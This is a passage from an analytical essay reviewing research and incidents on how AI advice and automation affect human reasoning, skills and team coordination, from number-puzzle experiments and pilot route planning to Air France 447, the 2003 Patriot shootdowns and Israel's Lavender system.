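There is little direct evidence on whether people accept wrong advice more often when they are in a hurry. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes an experiment in which medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples with help from AI. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 percent, the advice led them to abandon an estimate that had been on the right side of a 25 percent threshold. Time pressure did not change this rate, but the experts' estimates seemed less accurate under pressure.

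The 7 percent is a share of all assessments, including those in which the AI was right or agreed with the expert, so it is not comparable with the 65 percent of wrong instructions that students followed in the cockpit simulator. The advice led to only 29 improvements on the same threshold, so by that measure it did more harm than good. Because the usable sample was small, the paper relies on descriptive statistics, which cannot rule out a moderate effect of time pressure in either direction.

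How much people rely on AI may depend on how much time they have before and after seeing its suggestion. Hou and colleagues cite research in which people relied more on AI if they had little time to look at a problem before seeing its suggestion. Other research they cite found that people followed AI less blindly when they had enough time to decide afterwards. A dispatcher who has listened to a caller for a minute is therefore better able to judge an alert than one who sees it as soon as the call begins, but waiting that minute delays the warning.

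Using advice can also take extra time. In the simulated consultations by Cusacovich and colleagues, doctors took 10.7 percent longer on average when they had the AI assistant. That delay is usually acceptable for a family doctor, but adding the same percentage to a dispatcher's 1.7 minutes would take about 11 seconds, or half of the lead that the Copenhagen model offered.

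## How advice changes the way people reason

The family doctors who took longer with an AI assistant may have spent the extra time thinking about the patient, or working out why the assistant had suggested a particular disease. Counting right and wrong answers doesn't show which they did. The difference matters in a crisis because someone busy explaining a piece of advice may stop looking for other explanations of the situation. Even advice that people end up rejecting can affect which frames they consider and which facts they look for.

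### Trying to explain an odd suggestion

Di Prisco and Dello Russo (2026), in *Sensemaking and AI*, studied what people do with a strange suggestion from an AI when their own approach seems to have just failed. Each participant was given four number puzzles, and for each one had to fill in the gaps in a sequence and explain the answer. The first two were easy, and the numbers always went up, so participants came to expect this. The third worked the same way, but the researchers told half the participants they had got it wrong.

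The fourth sequence was 4, 12, blank, 28, blank. The obvious solution is to add eight each time, giving 20 and 36. An AI tool, supposedly 70 percent accurate, suggested 40 and 36 instead, so that the numbers went up, down and up. This answer can be justified, since the first and last numbers add up to 40 and so do the second and fourth, but nobody who worked without the tool came up with it.

The first experiment included 193 employed graduates, 93 of whom saw the suggestion. Participants who thought they had failed the third puzzle had about three times the odds of accepting the suggestion, though this estimate is imprecise (95 percent confidence interval 1.1 to 8.1). If the two groups were about the same size, roughly 40 percent accepted it after bad news and 18 percent after good news. Only three of the roughly 27 people who accepted the suggestion could explain it, although the researchers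 had warned that they would halve the bonus for a correct answer without an explanation.

Accepting the suggestion may have been reasonable. Someone who is 95 percent sure of their own method should usually ignore a tool that is right 70 percent of the time, but if bad news cuts that confidence to 50 percent, the tool becomes the better bet. The bad news was false, but the participants could not have known that. The comparison also leaves out 39 people who chose not to look at the suggestion. They resembled the others on the traits the researchers measured but may have been more confident in their own answers.

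In the second experiment, 50 master's students thought aloud while they worked on the same puzzles, and all of them saw the suggestion. Those who thought they had failed the third puzzle spent an average of 106 seconds trying to justify the suggestion, compared with 41 seconds for the others. The two groups did not differ significantly in the time they spent on anything else, including searching for their own solution.

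Of the 11 students who accepted the suggestion, seven considered nothing else once they had seen it. Di Prisco and Dello Russo call this "problematization pivoting". The student stops trying to complete the sequence and instead tries to explain the AI's answer, assuming it must be right. One student recalled becoming "obsessed with finding the pattern by looking at the solution". Some never found a pattern and accepted the answer anyway.

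But most students did not do this. Of the 25 who thought they had failed, 17 tried to explain the suggestion and then rejected it. Seven accepted it, compared with four of the other 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The clearest difference was that 11 of the students who thought they had been right so far rejected it with little or no thought, while only one of those who thought they had failed did so. Apparent failure therefore made students more open to an answer that didn't fit their frame. That is a sensible response to a surprise, and it would have helped them if the AI's suggestion had been based on something they had missed.

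The third experiment measured the effect on performance. The researchers told all 163 participants that they had got the third puzzle wrong, then gave each person one of three suggestions or none.

| Suggestion for the fourth puzzle | Completed sequence | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 89.7% | 75 seconds |
| Fits the earlier puzzles | 4, 12, 16, 28, 44 | 90% | 88 seconds |
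| Odd but explainable | 4, 12, 40, 28, 36 | 100% | 107 seconds |
| Absurd | 4, 12, 48, 28, 36 | 65% | 118 seconds |

People could accept the odd suggestion and still be right, because an answer counted as correct if it fitted any possible pattern. The absurd suggestion fitted no pattern, and it cut the share of correct answers by about 25 percentage points. People who saw it did worst and also took the longest, so a supervisor who took slow decisions as a sign of careful checking would have had the most confidence in their answers.

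This experiment had no group that thought it had succeeded at the third puzzle, so it can't show whether the apparent failure made the absurd suggestion more harmful. *Are we more likely to believe AI when it is wrong?*, an article from di Prisco's business school, IÉSEG, suggests that AI influences people most when it is most likely to be wrong, because rare events upset people's expectations and are also scarce in AI training data. That is plausible, but the puzzles did not test it, because the researchers decided when the AI would be wrong.

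### What the puzzles leave out

The puzzles show that trying to understand a suggestion can displace other thinking, but they are weak evidence of how often this happens in a crisis. Participants had only five numbers to examine, whereas a doctor who doubts a suggested diagnosis can go back to the patient. Unlike Petrov when he doubted the satellite warning, participants also had no special knowledge to compare with the tool's answer.

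Di Prisco and Dello Russo think the effect may be stronger in real organisations than in their results, because it is easier to tell a plausible story about an ambiguous situation than to invent a reason for a wrong number. They offer this as a hypothesis, and professionals' extra knowledge could instead weaken the effect.

Nobody in the experiments had a deadline either. The students who thought they had failed spent an extra 65 seconds on the suggestion, more than three times the 20-second lead of the Copenhagen cardiac arrest alerts. A dispatcher could not spend that long. A deadline might make people stop searching sooner and rely on their own judgement, or it might make them accept the suggestion because they had no time to find anything better.

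The timing of advice may also matter. Cheng and Houben (2026) argue in *Who's Sense is This?* that an AI will often present its interpretation while people's own understanding is still vague, which could direct them to one perspective before they have checked it. They don't test this in an experiment, but a much older experiment with airline pilots is relevant.

### Routes around a storm

In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) asked 30 airline pilots to replan four flights that had run into bad weather. The pilots averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. Ten of them drew their own routes on a map, and the computer worked out the fuel and arrival time. Another ten could also ask the computer for the shortest route within limits they set, such as no turbulence. The last ten started with a route suggested by the computer,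 but could still draw their own or ask for another.

On the first flight, every pilot went north of the storm. Eighteen of the 20 who could get a route from the computer took the one it suggested. Of those who drew their own, only two chose that route, and six stayed farther from the storm. Layton and colleagues attributed the difference to the act of drawing. The pilots had to build the route one leg at a time, so they zoomed in on the point where they could turn south and saw how close the shorter path came to the storm. That led them to ask what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Pilots who saw a finished route on a national map mostly checked that it looked clear of the weather.

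Both routes were reasonable. On the second flight, drawing their own routes put pilots at a disadvantage. Four of the ten pilots who did so went south into headwinds, using about 3 percent more fuel and taking eight minutes longer. Three pilots in that group had not looked at the winds. Only one of the 20 pilots with more help from the computer did not go north.

For the third flight, the researchers chose a case that the computer would handle badly. The computer treated the weather forecast as certain and suggested an eastern route between two severe thunderstorms that might grow together. Four of the ten pilots who saw this route at the start chose it, as did three of the ten who could ask for routes and one of the ten who could only draw their own.

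The four pilots seem to have considered alternatives rather than simply obeying the computer. Nine of the ten pilots in their group had worked out more than one kind of route in detail, compared with five of those who drew their own and three of those who could ask for one. Several pilots who saw the suggestion at the start worked out a western route but rejected it only because the forecast included moderate turbulence near the end. They did not ask how reliable the forecast was there before falling back on the eastern route. One of them said afterwards that he would have preferred to go west.

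Layton and colleagues therefore consider "overreliance" too shallow an explanation. The pilots did look for alternatives, but they fell back on the computer's suggestion when an alternative had a flaw. They also didn't question the computer's assumption that the forecast was correct. Advising them to consider other options might not have helped, because nearly all of them already had.

The differences on the first flight are unlikely to be due to chance. On the third, four of the ten pilots who were given a suggestion chose a poor plan, compared with one pilot who was given none, and that difference could easily be due to chance. Layton and colleagues write that the design could "induce 40% of the pilots" to choose the poor plan, but since one pilot chose it without a suggestion, the suggestion accounts for at most three of the four. Another pilot who drew his own route went all the way around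 the storms to the east, using 24 percent more fuel than the better western route. On the fourth flight, which had fewer plausible routes, the three groups made similar choices.

Layton and colleagues had expected early suggestions to make pilots think less about uncertainty, but had not foreseen that this would happen on the first flight. They admitted that, like the pilots, they had not considered what would happen if the forecast was wrong.

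### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed. At 2:10:05 a.m. the autopilot disconnected, and the co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed from 35,000 to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose. The crew never did so for long enough, and the flight recording ended less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

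The captain was resting when the speed readings failed. The two co-pilots noticed within about 11 seconds, but they did not connect the failure with the procedure for unreliable airspeed. The BEA, the French agency that investigated the crash, thought their training might explain why. They had practised the procedure a few months earlier, but without the string of error messages that now appeared on their screens. None of those messages showed the cause. The co-pilots knew that the flight was no longer routine but had no explanation for what was happening.

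The crew had a flight director, a display with crossbars that recommend where the pilot should point the nose. The crossbars disappeared when the autopilot disconnected, then came back. The procedure for unreliable airspeed recommends switching the flight director off, because its guidance may be wrong, but the crew left it on. Four seconds before the stall warning began to sound continuously, the crossbars reappeared in a mode that gave guidance for a climb of 1,400 feet a minute.

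The BEA thought the crossbars probably influenced the co-pilot at the controls. They may have led him to raise the nose to about 12.5 degrees, which was far too steep at cruising altitude. He could also have remembered that angle from the procedure for a stall warning just after takeoff. The BEA suggested that the agreement between the crossbars and the procedure may have been one of the few things in the cockpit that made sense to him.

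Other cues also suggested the wrong frame. The noise and shaking may have made the pilot think the aircraft was flying too fast, and at one point he said "I have the impression we have speed". The stall warning sounded for 54 seconds, then stopped when the speed readings became invalid, although the aircraft was still stalled. When he lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. A pilot judging by the warning could have concluded that lowering the nose was a mistake.

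Di Prisco and Dello Russo cite the crash as a case in which the flight director disrupted the pilots' reasoning. AINonline's *Final AF447 Report Suggests Pilot Slavishly Followed Flight Director Pitch-Up Commands* (2012) makes a stronger claim in its headline, but notes that the BEA explained most, but not all, of the nose-up inputs this way. The first input came as the crossbars disappeared, so the flight director cannot have caused the start of the climb. When the crossbars first reappeared, they indicated that the pilot should lower the nose, and he did so to some extent. He never said that he was following them. The evidence fits a narrower claim, that bad guidance helped keep him responding wrongly after he had already lost his understanding of the situation.

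The other co-pilot's behaviour may match the puzzle experiments better. He read out the error messages while the aircraft climbed, and the BEA thought that finding the fault had become more important to him than watching the flight path. When he noticed the climb, he told his colleague several times to go down, then went back to looking for the fault. He switched the source of his colleague's speed readings just as the original source was about to recover, which left the wrong speed on the display for longer. Like the students who tried to justify the number 40, he was trying to explain what the machine was doing. But he had good reason to investigate a real fault in the instruments, whereas the students had no need to explain the AI's answer.

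### Losing track of the task

The Air France co-pilots had to take over without warning from an autopilot that had been flying normally. Endsley and Esin Kiris studied this out-of-the-loop problem in 1995 by automating a navigation task with an expert system, a program that gives advice based on rules. They varied how much control people kept, then made the system fail. Poor situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure, and awareness depended heavily on how much control people had kept.

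Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive thinking. People who choose a route themselves have to compare the options and notice how they differ. Those who watch a system choose can see the same map without making that comparison, so they have to start it from the beginning when the system fails. Similarly, Layton's pilots could see a finished route without noticing how close it came to the storm.

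*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined 18 experiments on how automation affects human performance. It ranked systems by degree of automation, which rises when a machine does more of a given stage of the work or takes over a later stage. With more automation, people did better at routine work and had a lower workload, but they had poorer situation awareness and did worse when the automation failed. These losses were most likely when a system selected actions as well as analysing information, which is roughly the difference between a recommendation display and a status display.

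Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the system fails and how much harm each failure does. Suppose a system saves an operator 10 seconds on each routine decision but adds 60 seconds to each decision when it fails. It saves time overall if it fails on fewer than one decision in seven. But a 60-second delay could be fatal, and the 10 seconds saved on routine decisions may matter very little. On Air France 447, the continuous stall warning began only 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected.

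Not every experiment fits the pattern. Endsley and David Kaber compared many ways of dividing a task between a person and a computer in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). Having the computer carry out actions helped in normal conditions but hindered recovery after a failure, as Onnasch and colleagues would expect. However, people had better situation awareness when the computer chose between the options. A person who doesn't have to make every choice may have more attention left for the situation, as supporters of fast machine interpretation hope.

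Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that the trade-off applies to complex workplaces. In 2020 they reported control-room results that did not show it. They argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, and behave so unpredictably that researchers cannot deduce how people will perform in them from experiments on simpler tasks.

This objection is serious for crisis work. Control-room operators know their plant, have several sources of information and work with colleagues, any of which could protect their understanding when a system takes over part of the job. But realistic experiments can usually include only a few crews and a few failures, so they can easily miss a real effect. Operators may also do well in a simulator because they expect something to go wrong. The meta-analysis is good evidence that automation can weaken people's grasp of a task, but not of how much it does so in a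 particular control room or emergency department.

### Losing the skill itself

An operator who loses track of a task can catch up if there is time, but a lost skill takes longer to recover. Bainbridge predicted such losses in the 1980s, though it is hard to tell whether someone has lost a skill or never acquired it. For example, the BEA attributed the Air France co-pilot's abrupt movements partly to a lack of practice at flying by hand at high altitude. He may never have been very skilled at it.

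More direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI tools can mark suspicious growths on the screen as the camera moves. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish centres that began using such a tool in late 2021 and then did some examinations with it and some without. The doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

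In the three months before the tool arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4 percent of the 648 examinations done without AI, a drop of six percentage points, or about a fifth. The drop is unlikely to be due to chance, since its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points.

Critics pointed out that something else might have changed at the same time. The centres carried out 1,382 examinations in the later period, so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed. The patients may have differed too. The doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of the later examinations that used AI, also below the rate before the tool arrived. If doctors had only become worse at working without the tool, the rate with it should have stayed at least as high as before, unless the tool made up for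 only part of the loss.

Three months is also a short time for an experienced doctor to lose a skill. The doctors may instead have lost a habit, such as searching every fold of the bowel without waiting for a mark on the screen. A reminder might restore a habit within a day, while a lost skill would need weeks of practice. To find out which was lost, researchers could randomly assign doctors to work with or without the tool for several months, then test everyone twice without it, once with a reminder to search actively.

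## Whether teams keep a shared understanding

In most crises, a colleague such as a second pilot or an ambulance partner could notice what the software has missed, whereas a doctor performing a colonoscopy may be the only person looking. But colleagues can catch a machine's mistake only if they know enough about the situation to see that something is wrong. That depends on the team's shared understanding, which members have when their pictures of the situation and of each other's tasks overlap enough for them to coordinate.

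The members of a team don't all need to know the same things. When a child's heart stops, the nurse preparing the drugs has to know the exact dose of adrenaline, but the team leader doesn't. Both need to know when the child had the last dose, or the child may get two doses or none. *Checklist- and algorithm-based simulation training produce comparable improvements*, a study of trauma teams, lists duplicated tasks, omitted tasks and delays as plausible results of mismatches in what team members understand.

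### How crisis teams build it

Ambulance crews start building a shared understanding before they reach the patient. The American clinicians interviewed by Hou and colleagues said they discuss treatments and doses on the drive. Partners who have never worked together explain at the start of a shift how they like to do things, while regular partners learn each other's non-verbal signals. At the scene, one partner usually examines and treats the patient while the other talks to the family, so each soon has facts the other lacks. Dividing the work this way is effective only while people keep to their roles, and the smokejumpers at Mann Gulch did not keep to theirs.

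Hearing each other talk also helps team members keep a shared understanding. The leader of a resuscitation team should think aloud and ask colleagues for cross-checks, according to *Getting ON-TRAC, a team-centred design study of a reflexivity aid*. A nurse who hears the leader say "I think she's bleeding internally" can object, or fetch blood without waiting for an order. Stress tends to make teams coordinate silently, which may be quicker but keeps members from hearing what their colleagues think.

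Good teammates pass on information before anyone asks for it. Researchers call this pushing information, and they call asking for it pulling. To push information, people have to know what their colleagues will need next. One emergency medical technician told Hou and colleagues that working with paramedics meant thinking beyond the technician's own job to keep up with them.

Members also have to challenge one another, which is difficult in a hurry. One paramedic said that when a partner suddenly changes approach, you go along with it and "figure it out later". The partners then agree on what to do, but only one of them knows the reason for the change.

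Decision support can change all these habits. A shared screen may give the team common facts without anyone announcing them, but an answer on one person's phone leaves the others uninformed. People who can ask a machine may talk to each other less. If everyone gets their information from the same system, they will all receive its mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

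### From the emergency call to the hospital

Hou and colleagues interviewed their 25 clinicians in June and July 2025 about each stage of an emergency. Nineteen described how information degrades on its way from the caller to the crew. One compared this to the game of telephone, in which a message changes as each player whispers it to the next.

The trouble often starts when a dispatcher has to fit a panicking caller's emergency into a category. One clinician worked with dispatchers who used "injury major" for anything from a hurt toe to an amputation, and had often gone to a reported abdominal pain and found a cardiac arrest. The clinicians suggested transcription as one use of AI. A transcript would help because the crew could read the caller's own words. Some services already use AI to interpret what callers say, but one technician complained that it asked only a few very basic questions.

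An ambulance crew might hear over the radio that a patient is unresponsive, then read in the dispatch notes that the patient is having seizures. The crew can tell from the contradiction that nobody is sure what is wrong. Software that merged the radio report and the notes into one summary could hide the contradiction. Crews also assess every patient themselves because they have learned to distrust the first report, and they might do this less carefully if an AI summary had been right the last fifty times.

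Distance can also make it harder for a team to keep a shared understanding. One paramedic in a remote area wanted a helicopter for a critically ill patient, but a colleague who was still on the way refused. The two had no direct contact, so a third person relayed the findings. Live readings from the patient's monitor would have given the colleague better information for the decision.

At the hospital, the crew has to report what they found and did, largely from memory. Software that logged each treatment as it happened would make this handover more complete. But talking in person lets a nurse ask about something missing from the report, and lets the crew insist that a patient is sicker than they look. One paramedic described having to insist after hospital staff directed a patient to the waiting room. If a hospital replaced the conversation with an automatic summary, nurses and crews would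 lose these chances to catch omissions and misjudgments.

Hou and colleagues asked the clinicians to imagine an AI that was always accurate. The clinicians' suggestions therefore show where they want help, but are weak evidence of how a fallible tool would affect their work. The researchers advise designers to support the way crews already share the thinking, and to keep the radio, telephone and vehicle computer separate so that crews have a backup when one fails.

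### Whether a second person catches the machine's errors

In the cockpit experiments, a second person helped surprisingly little. In Skitka's second experiment, 144 students worked as 48 pairs and 48 individuals, and the pairs did not reliably miss fewer unannounced events or follow fewer wrong instructions. On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events, or about 31 percent, and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions.

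If a student working alone misses 31 percent of unannounced events, two partners watching independently should both miss the same event only about 10 percent of the time. An experiment this large would very probably have detected such an improvement. One explanation for the lack of improvement is social loafing, in which people make less effort when they share responsibility for a task. Skitka cites an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors spotting brief flashes on a screen as people working alone.

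However, the student acting as co-pilot could observe only part of the time, because co-pilots also had to solve 75 multiplication problems, which represented their other duties. Only the pilot could press the buttons. Real co-pilots are busy too, but they know their aircraft and train to check each other.

Mosier and colleagues (2001) ran a parallel experiment with professional pilots in two-person crews at NASA's Ames Research Center. According to Skitka, automation bias remained a problem for these crews as well. The experiment shows that trained crews do not catch every error, but no pilots flew alone for comparison, so it cannot show whether the second pilot caught some of them.

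### When a machine replaces a teammate

Teams can also lose information when a machine takes over one member's job. *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2018) studied this in simulated drone missions. Each team had a navigator, a pilot and a photographer, who communicated by text. The navigator told the pilot where the next target was, the photographer and pilot agreed on a height and speed, and the photographer then reported whether the picture was good. A team that did this promptly could move on to the next target without circling.

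Thirty teams each flew five 40-minute missions. The pilot was a computer program in ten teams, an ordinary participant in another ten, and a trained member of the research team in the rest. The program could fly the aircraft and request the information it needed, but it was poor at anticipating what its teammates needed. Teams with the program relied more on asking for information than on volunteering it, while all-human teams did the reverse.

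Teams with the program matched those with an ordinary human pilot on the overall score and in dealing with unexpected problems, but they were less efficient at photographing each target. Teams with the trained pilot did best on all three measures. Having a skilled communicator as the pilot therefore made more difference than simply having a human. The program predates today's language models, which can easily provide information without being asked, though too much of it could make the useful part hard to find.

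In an earlier experiment with the same simulator, all the pilots were human, but some teams believed theirs was a machine. Those teams planned less and were less efficient at photographing targets, although they gave the pilot more suggestions and reported a lower workload. So people's expectations of a machine may cause some of the change in a team.

In *Super Mario Meets AI*, Dell'Acqua, Kogut and Perkowski (2025) recruited 110 pairs to play a Nintendo game in which partners collect ingredients for a recipe, with two pairs sharing each screen. After six rounds, the game's built-in AI took over from one member of some pairs, and everyone played six more rounds. In solo play, the AI had collected an average of 7.5 ingredients per round and people 6.4, so a pair that gained the AI might have expected to improve.

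Harvard Business Review's *When AI Teammates Come On Board* (2024), an interview with Kogut, reports that pairs in which an AI replaced one member collected 8 percent fewer ingredients in the next round than pairs that kept both members. The gap halved over the following four rounds and disappeared in the last. Columbia Business School's *Understanding How AI Affects Team Performance* adds that people became worse at anticipating one another's movements and bumped into each other more. Performance fell most among the weakest players, while pairs of skilled players did slightly better with the AI than before.

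The comparison pairs had no change of members, so any new partner might have caused the same dip. Kogut replies that all-human pairs also got worse when they shared a screen with an AI player, but an unfamiliar human could have disrupted those pairs too. The recovery is encouraging for teams that can practise with a new system beforehand, though a crew that first uses it during an emergency may not have six rounds to adjust.

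### Trauma teams with ChatGPT

*Integrating Large Language Models Into Trauma Education for Medical Students* (Gustafsson, Lehtonen-Smeds and Pakkasjärvi, 2026) tested how access to a language model affects a team's conversation. The study had 41 final-year medical students in Finland, in eight teams of four to six who had trained together before. Four randomly chosen teams had a laptop with ChatGPT-4o mini and no instructions on how to use it. All eight teams worked through the same 18 trauma tasks, from placing a chest tube to naming the compartments of the lower leg.

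A facilitator rated each team's collaboration from 1 to 5. The four teams without ChatGPT all scored 5, and the four with it scored 3, 3, 4 and 5. Students with ChatGPT talked less, and often turned to the laptop screen or read the output in silence. They were not consistently slower, probably because consulting ChatGPT replaced part of the discussion.

The difference in ratings could be due to chance (P = .08). The facilitator also knew which teams had ChatGPT. The ratings depended partly on how many members spoke, so a team that worked well in silence would have scored poorly. The ratings are therefore better evidence of less talking than of poor teamwork.

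The answers are more revealing. All eight teams succeeded at 14 of the tasks, and they differed on these four:

| Task | Correct without ChatGPT | Correct with ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| List the contents of each compartment of the lower leg | 2 of 4 teams | 4 of 4 teams |
| Describe how surgeons repair a shinbone with a nail inside it | 3 of 4 teams | 0 of 4 teams |
| Rank the common complications of that operation | 2 of 4 teams | 0 of 4 teams |
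| Say when a patient with a chest drain needs open-chest surgery | 4 of 4 teams | 0 of 4 teams |

Teams without ChatGPT got an average of 16.75 tasks right and teams with it got 15, a difference that could be due to chance (P = .06). But all four teams with ChatGPT got the same 15 right and the same three wrong, as one would expect if they all drew on one source that helped them with the anatomy and misled them elsewhere. The last task divided the eight teams exactly by whether they had ChatGPT. If ChatGPT had made no difference, a task that half the teams failed would divide them that way only about once in 35 times.

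Nobody can check this explanation, because Gustafsson and colleagues kept no record of what the students typed or what ChatGPT answered. ChatGPT may have given wrong answers, or answers so vague that the students guessed. The students wrote in Finnish, which probably made the answers worse, and the model was a small, free one from before the spring of 2025. A current model would probably make fewer mistakes on such questions, but teams using it could still share its mistakes.

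The students with ChatGPT gained less confidence from the session than the others, but the two groups remembered about the same amount four weeks later. Any harm was therefore limited to how the ChatGPT group worked during the tasks, with no sign of a lasting loss of knowledge.

### One screen for everyone

The strongest experimental evidence for better coordination comes from a system that showed information to the whole team. Cheng, Manzano and colleagues tested the system in simulated cardiac arrests at children's hospitals in Calgary and Geneva (*Impact of an augmented reality-based decision support system on teamwork*, 2026). Each of the 18 teams had a leader, a nurse preparing drugs, a nurse keeping the record, and three actors in the other roles.

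In nine teams, the nurse keeping the record entered events on a tablet. A 65-inch wall screen then displayed the treatment protocol, timers, completed tasks and next steps. The leader and the medication nurse also wore headsets that showed information for their own jobs, such as drug doses for the nurse. The other nine teams had a pocket card and kept their records on paper.

Raters who watched the videos gave teams with the system an average teamwork score of 39.2 out of 54, and the other teams 35.8 (P = .03). Leaders with the system rated their workload 15 points lower on a 100-point scale, but raters saw no significant difference in how well they led. However, the raters could tell which teams had the headsets. Four of the nine leaders with the system were resuscitation instructors, compared with one of the other nine, which could account for some of the improvement.

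These teams may have done better than the students with ChatGPT because everyone could see the main display and nobody had to stop to write a question. The software also followed an established protocol, which left less room for error. But the teams in Calgary and Geneva were hospital staff, and the experiments differed in many other ways. Cheng and colleagues also cannot separate the effect of the wall screen from that of the headsets.

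The system depends heavily on one nurse's entries. If the nurse recorded a dose at the wrong time, the wall screen and the leader's timer could show the same error. On a team without the system, the leader and the medication nurse might each keep track of the time and notice if their times differed.

Disaster managers face the same choice on a larger scale. Their "common operating picture" is a shared view of an emergency, often a map, that several agencies keep up to date. Pak and Mostafavi describe how a mapping specialist might see water rising near an electrical substation while field crews report washed-out roads and a regional centre tracks space in the shelters. With all three facts on one map, a manager can see that the only shelter with room is about to lose its power and its access road. Pak and Mostafavi argue that AI could help combine such reports much faster, but they don't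 test this. The analysts in The Hague who never merged their case files do show how much a team can miss when its members don't combine what they know.

A common map can also make one report look like several. Suppose a commander thinks a bridge is equally likely to be open or closed, and that each source is right 80 percent of the time. If three independent sources all report that it is open, the probability that it is open is more than 98 percent. But if the police, fire and ambulance services are all reading the same symbol on the map, their three reports count as only one, and the probability is 80 percent. A commander who doesn't know where the reports came from could easily be far too confident.

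Pak and Mostafavi propose that agencies share updates but keep their own data and methods of analysis. Two agencies can then reach different conclusions about the bridge, and their disagreement is a reason to send a crew to look. This takes time, and it helps only if the map shows the disagreement instead of settling it automatically.

### Small teams and large emergencies

Most of these experiments involved two to six people in one room. By contrast, *Risk Mitigation Measures Captured by a Tertiary Hospital's Disaster Simulation* describes an exercise in which more than 200 staff at an Australian hospital spent three hours responding to a simulated grandstand collapse. A real collapse would also involve the police, the fire service and probably other hospitals.

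Large emergencies still involve many small teams, so the effects on conversation and attention could well appear in each ambulance and trauma room. The boundaries between organisations are harder to reproduce in a laboratory. The Finnish students had trained together, whereas the clinicians Hou and colleagues interviewed said that ambulance, fire and police crews don't know all of each other's policies. Pak and Mostafavi write that reviews of real incidents often find confusion, inconsistent data sharing and mismatched assumptions.

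A common map could therefore help more in a large emergency than in any of these experiments, because people in different agencies cannot look up and ask each other. Mistakes on the map could also be harder to correct. A field crew that doubts a symbol may not know who put it there, whereas a nurse who doubts a time on the wall screen can ask the colleague who entered it.

There is little direct research on how AI affects this kind of coordination. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, a 2026 review, found five studies on dispatch support. Three developed models from past records, one compared a language model's answers with those of experts, and one was a randomised trial. A model can agree with experts and still change what dispatchers, crews and hospitals tell one another. The staff time required is an obvious obstacle to studying this. Running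 the Australian exercise eight times, to match the number of teams in the Finnish trial, would take at least 4,800 hours.

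## Whether faster targeting left people time to judge

A field crew that doubts a symbol on a map can go and check it if there is time. Supporters of military AI say it gives officers time to think about what intelligence means, because they no longer have to gather and sort it. Critics expect commanders to use the saved time to attack more targets.

Suppose a team needs four hours to assemble the facts about a target and one hour to check them, so it handles two targets in a ten-hour day. Software then cuts the assembly to 15 minutes. The team could still handle two targets and check each for almost five hours, keep the one-hour check and handle eight, or shorten the check and handle even more. Commanders choose among these options, and they are often under pressure to strike before the enemy moves.

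### The Patriot batteries of 2003

The Patriot is an American air defence system whose software classifies what its radar detects, for example as an aircraft or a ballistic missile. Its designers automated much of the work because an incoming missile may leave crews very little time to stop it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen.

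The first was a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March. The software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes on radar, so the crew thought it was heading for them. They could examine its track on their screens but could not see the aircraft. They sent an electronic signal that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. They had no direct link to headquarters because their communications equipment was still in transit. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

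The British Ministry of Defence published its board of inquiry's findings in 2004. The board thought the software's definition of an anti-radiation missile was too broad, because it covered weapons from around the world, not just those Iraq might have. The crew had trained on generic threats but not on recognising false alarms. The board also concluded that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed if the crew had waited, but they had little reason to wait because they expected a missile to hit their radar.

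On 2 April a battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had misidentified as a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre writes in *Army of None* (2018) that nobody gave an order to fire. An officer told the crew to ready the launchers, and the system, which was in automatic mode, launched the missiles.

In 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance. It found that its operation had been largely automatic and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. This approach suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the batteries faced nine ballistic missiles while allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, even a very low rate of misclassification was dangerous. The task force wanted operators to be more involved and have more control.

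John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on the Patriot for much of his career, concluded in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the Army had automated tasks without working out what role this left for the crew, then failed to train people for that role. He shared Bainbridge's doubts about people's ability to monitor a machine, so he doubted that telling crews to be more vigilant would help much. He argued that a system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, even if a person formally has control.

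The Patriot freed its crews' time, since they had only nine missiles to deal with in about a month. But this didn't give them more than a minute to judge the Tornado. They could have used the free time beforehand, for example to practise with false alarms.

### Israel's Lavender system

An army choosing whom to attack from a list usually has more than a minute to decide. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. He cited six unnamed intelligence officers. One recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was male. Officers also described constant pressure to produce more targets.

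*Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) cites a magazine report that personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp", although there was evidence that Lavender was wrong as much as 10 percent of the time. At 20 seconds per name, one officer could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. If 10 percent of the names were wrong, the list would include 3,700 people by mistake, and checking that each person was male would catch only the women among them.

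Spending ten minutes on the same check would catch no more of them. Extra time helps only if the officer looks for evidence that could show the target is not a militant, such as signs that a phone has changed hands.

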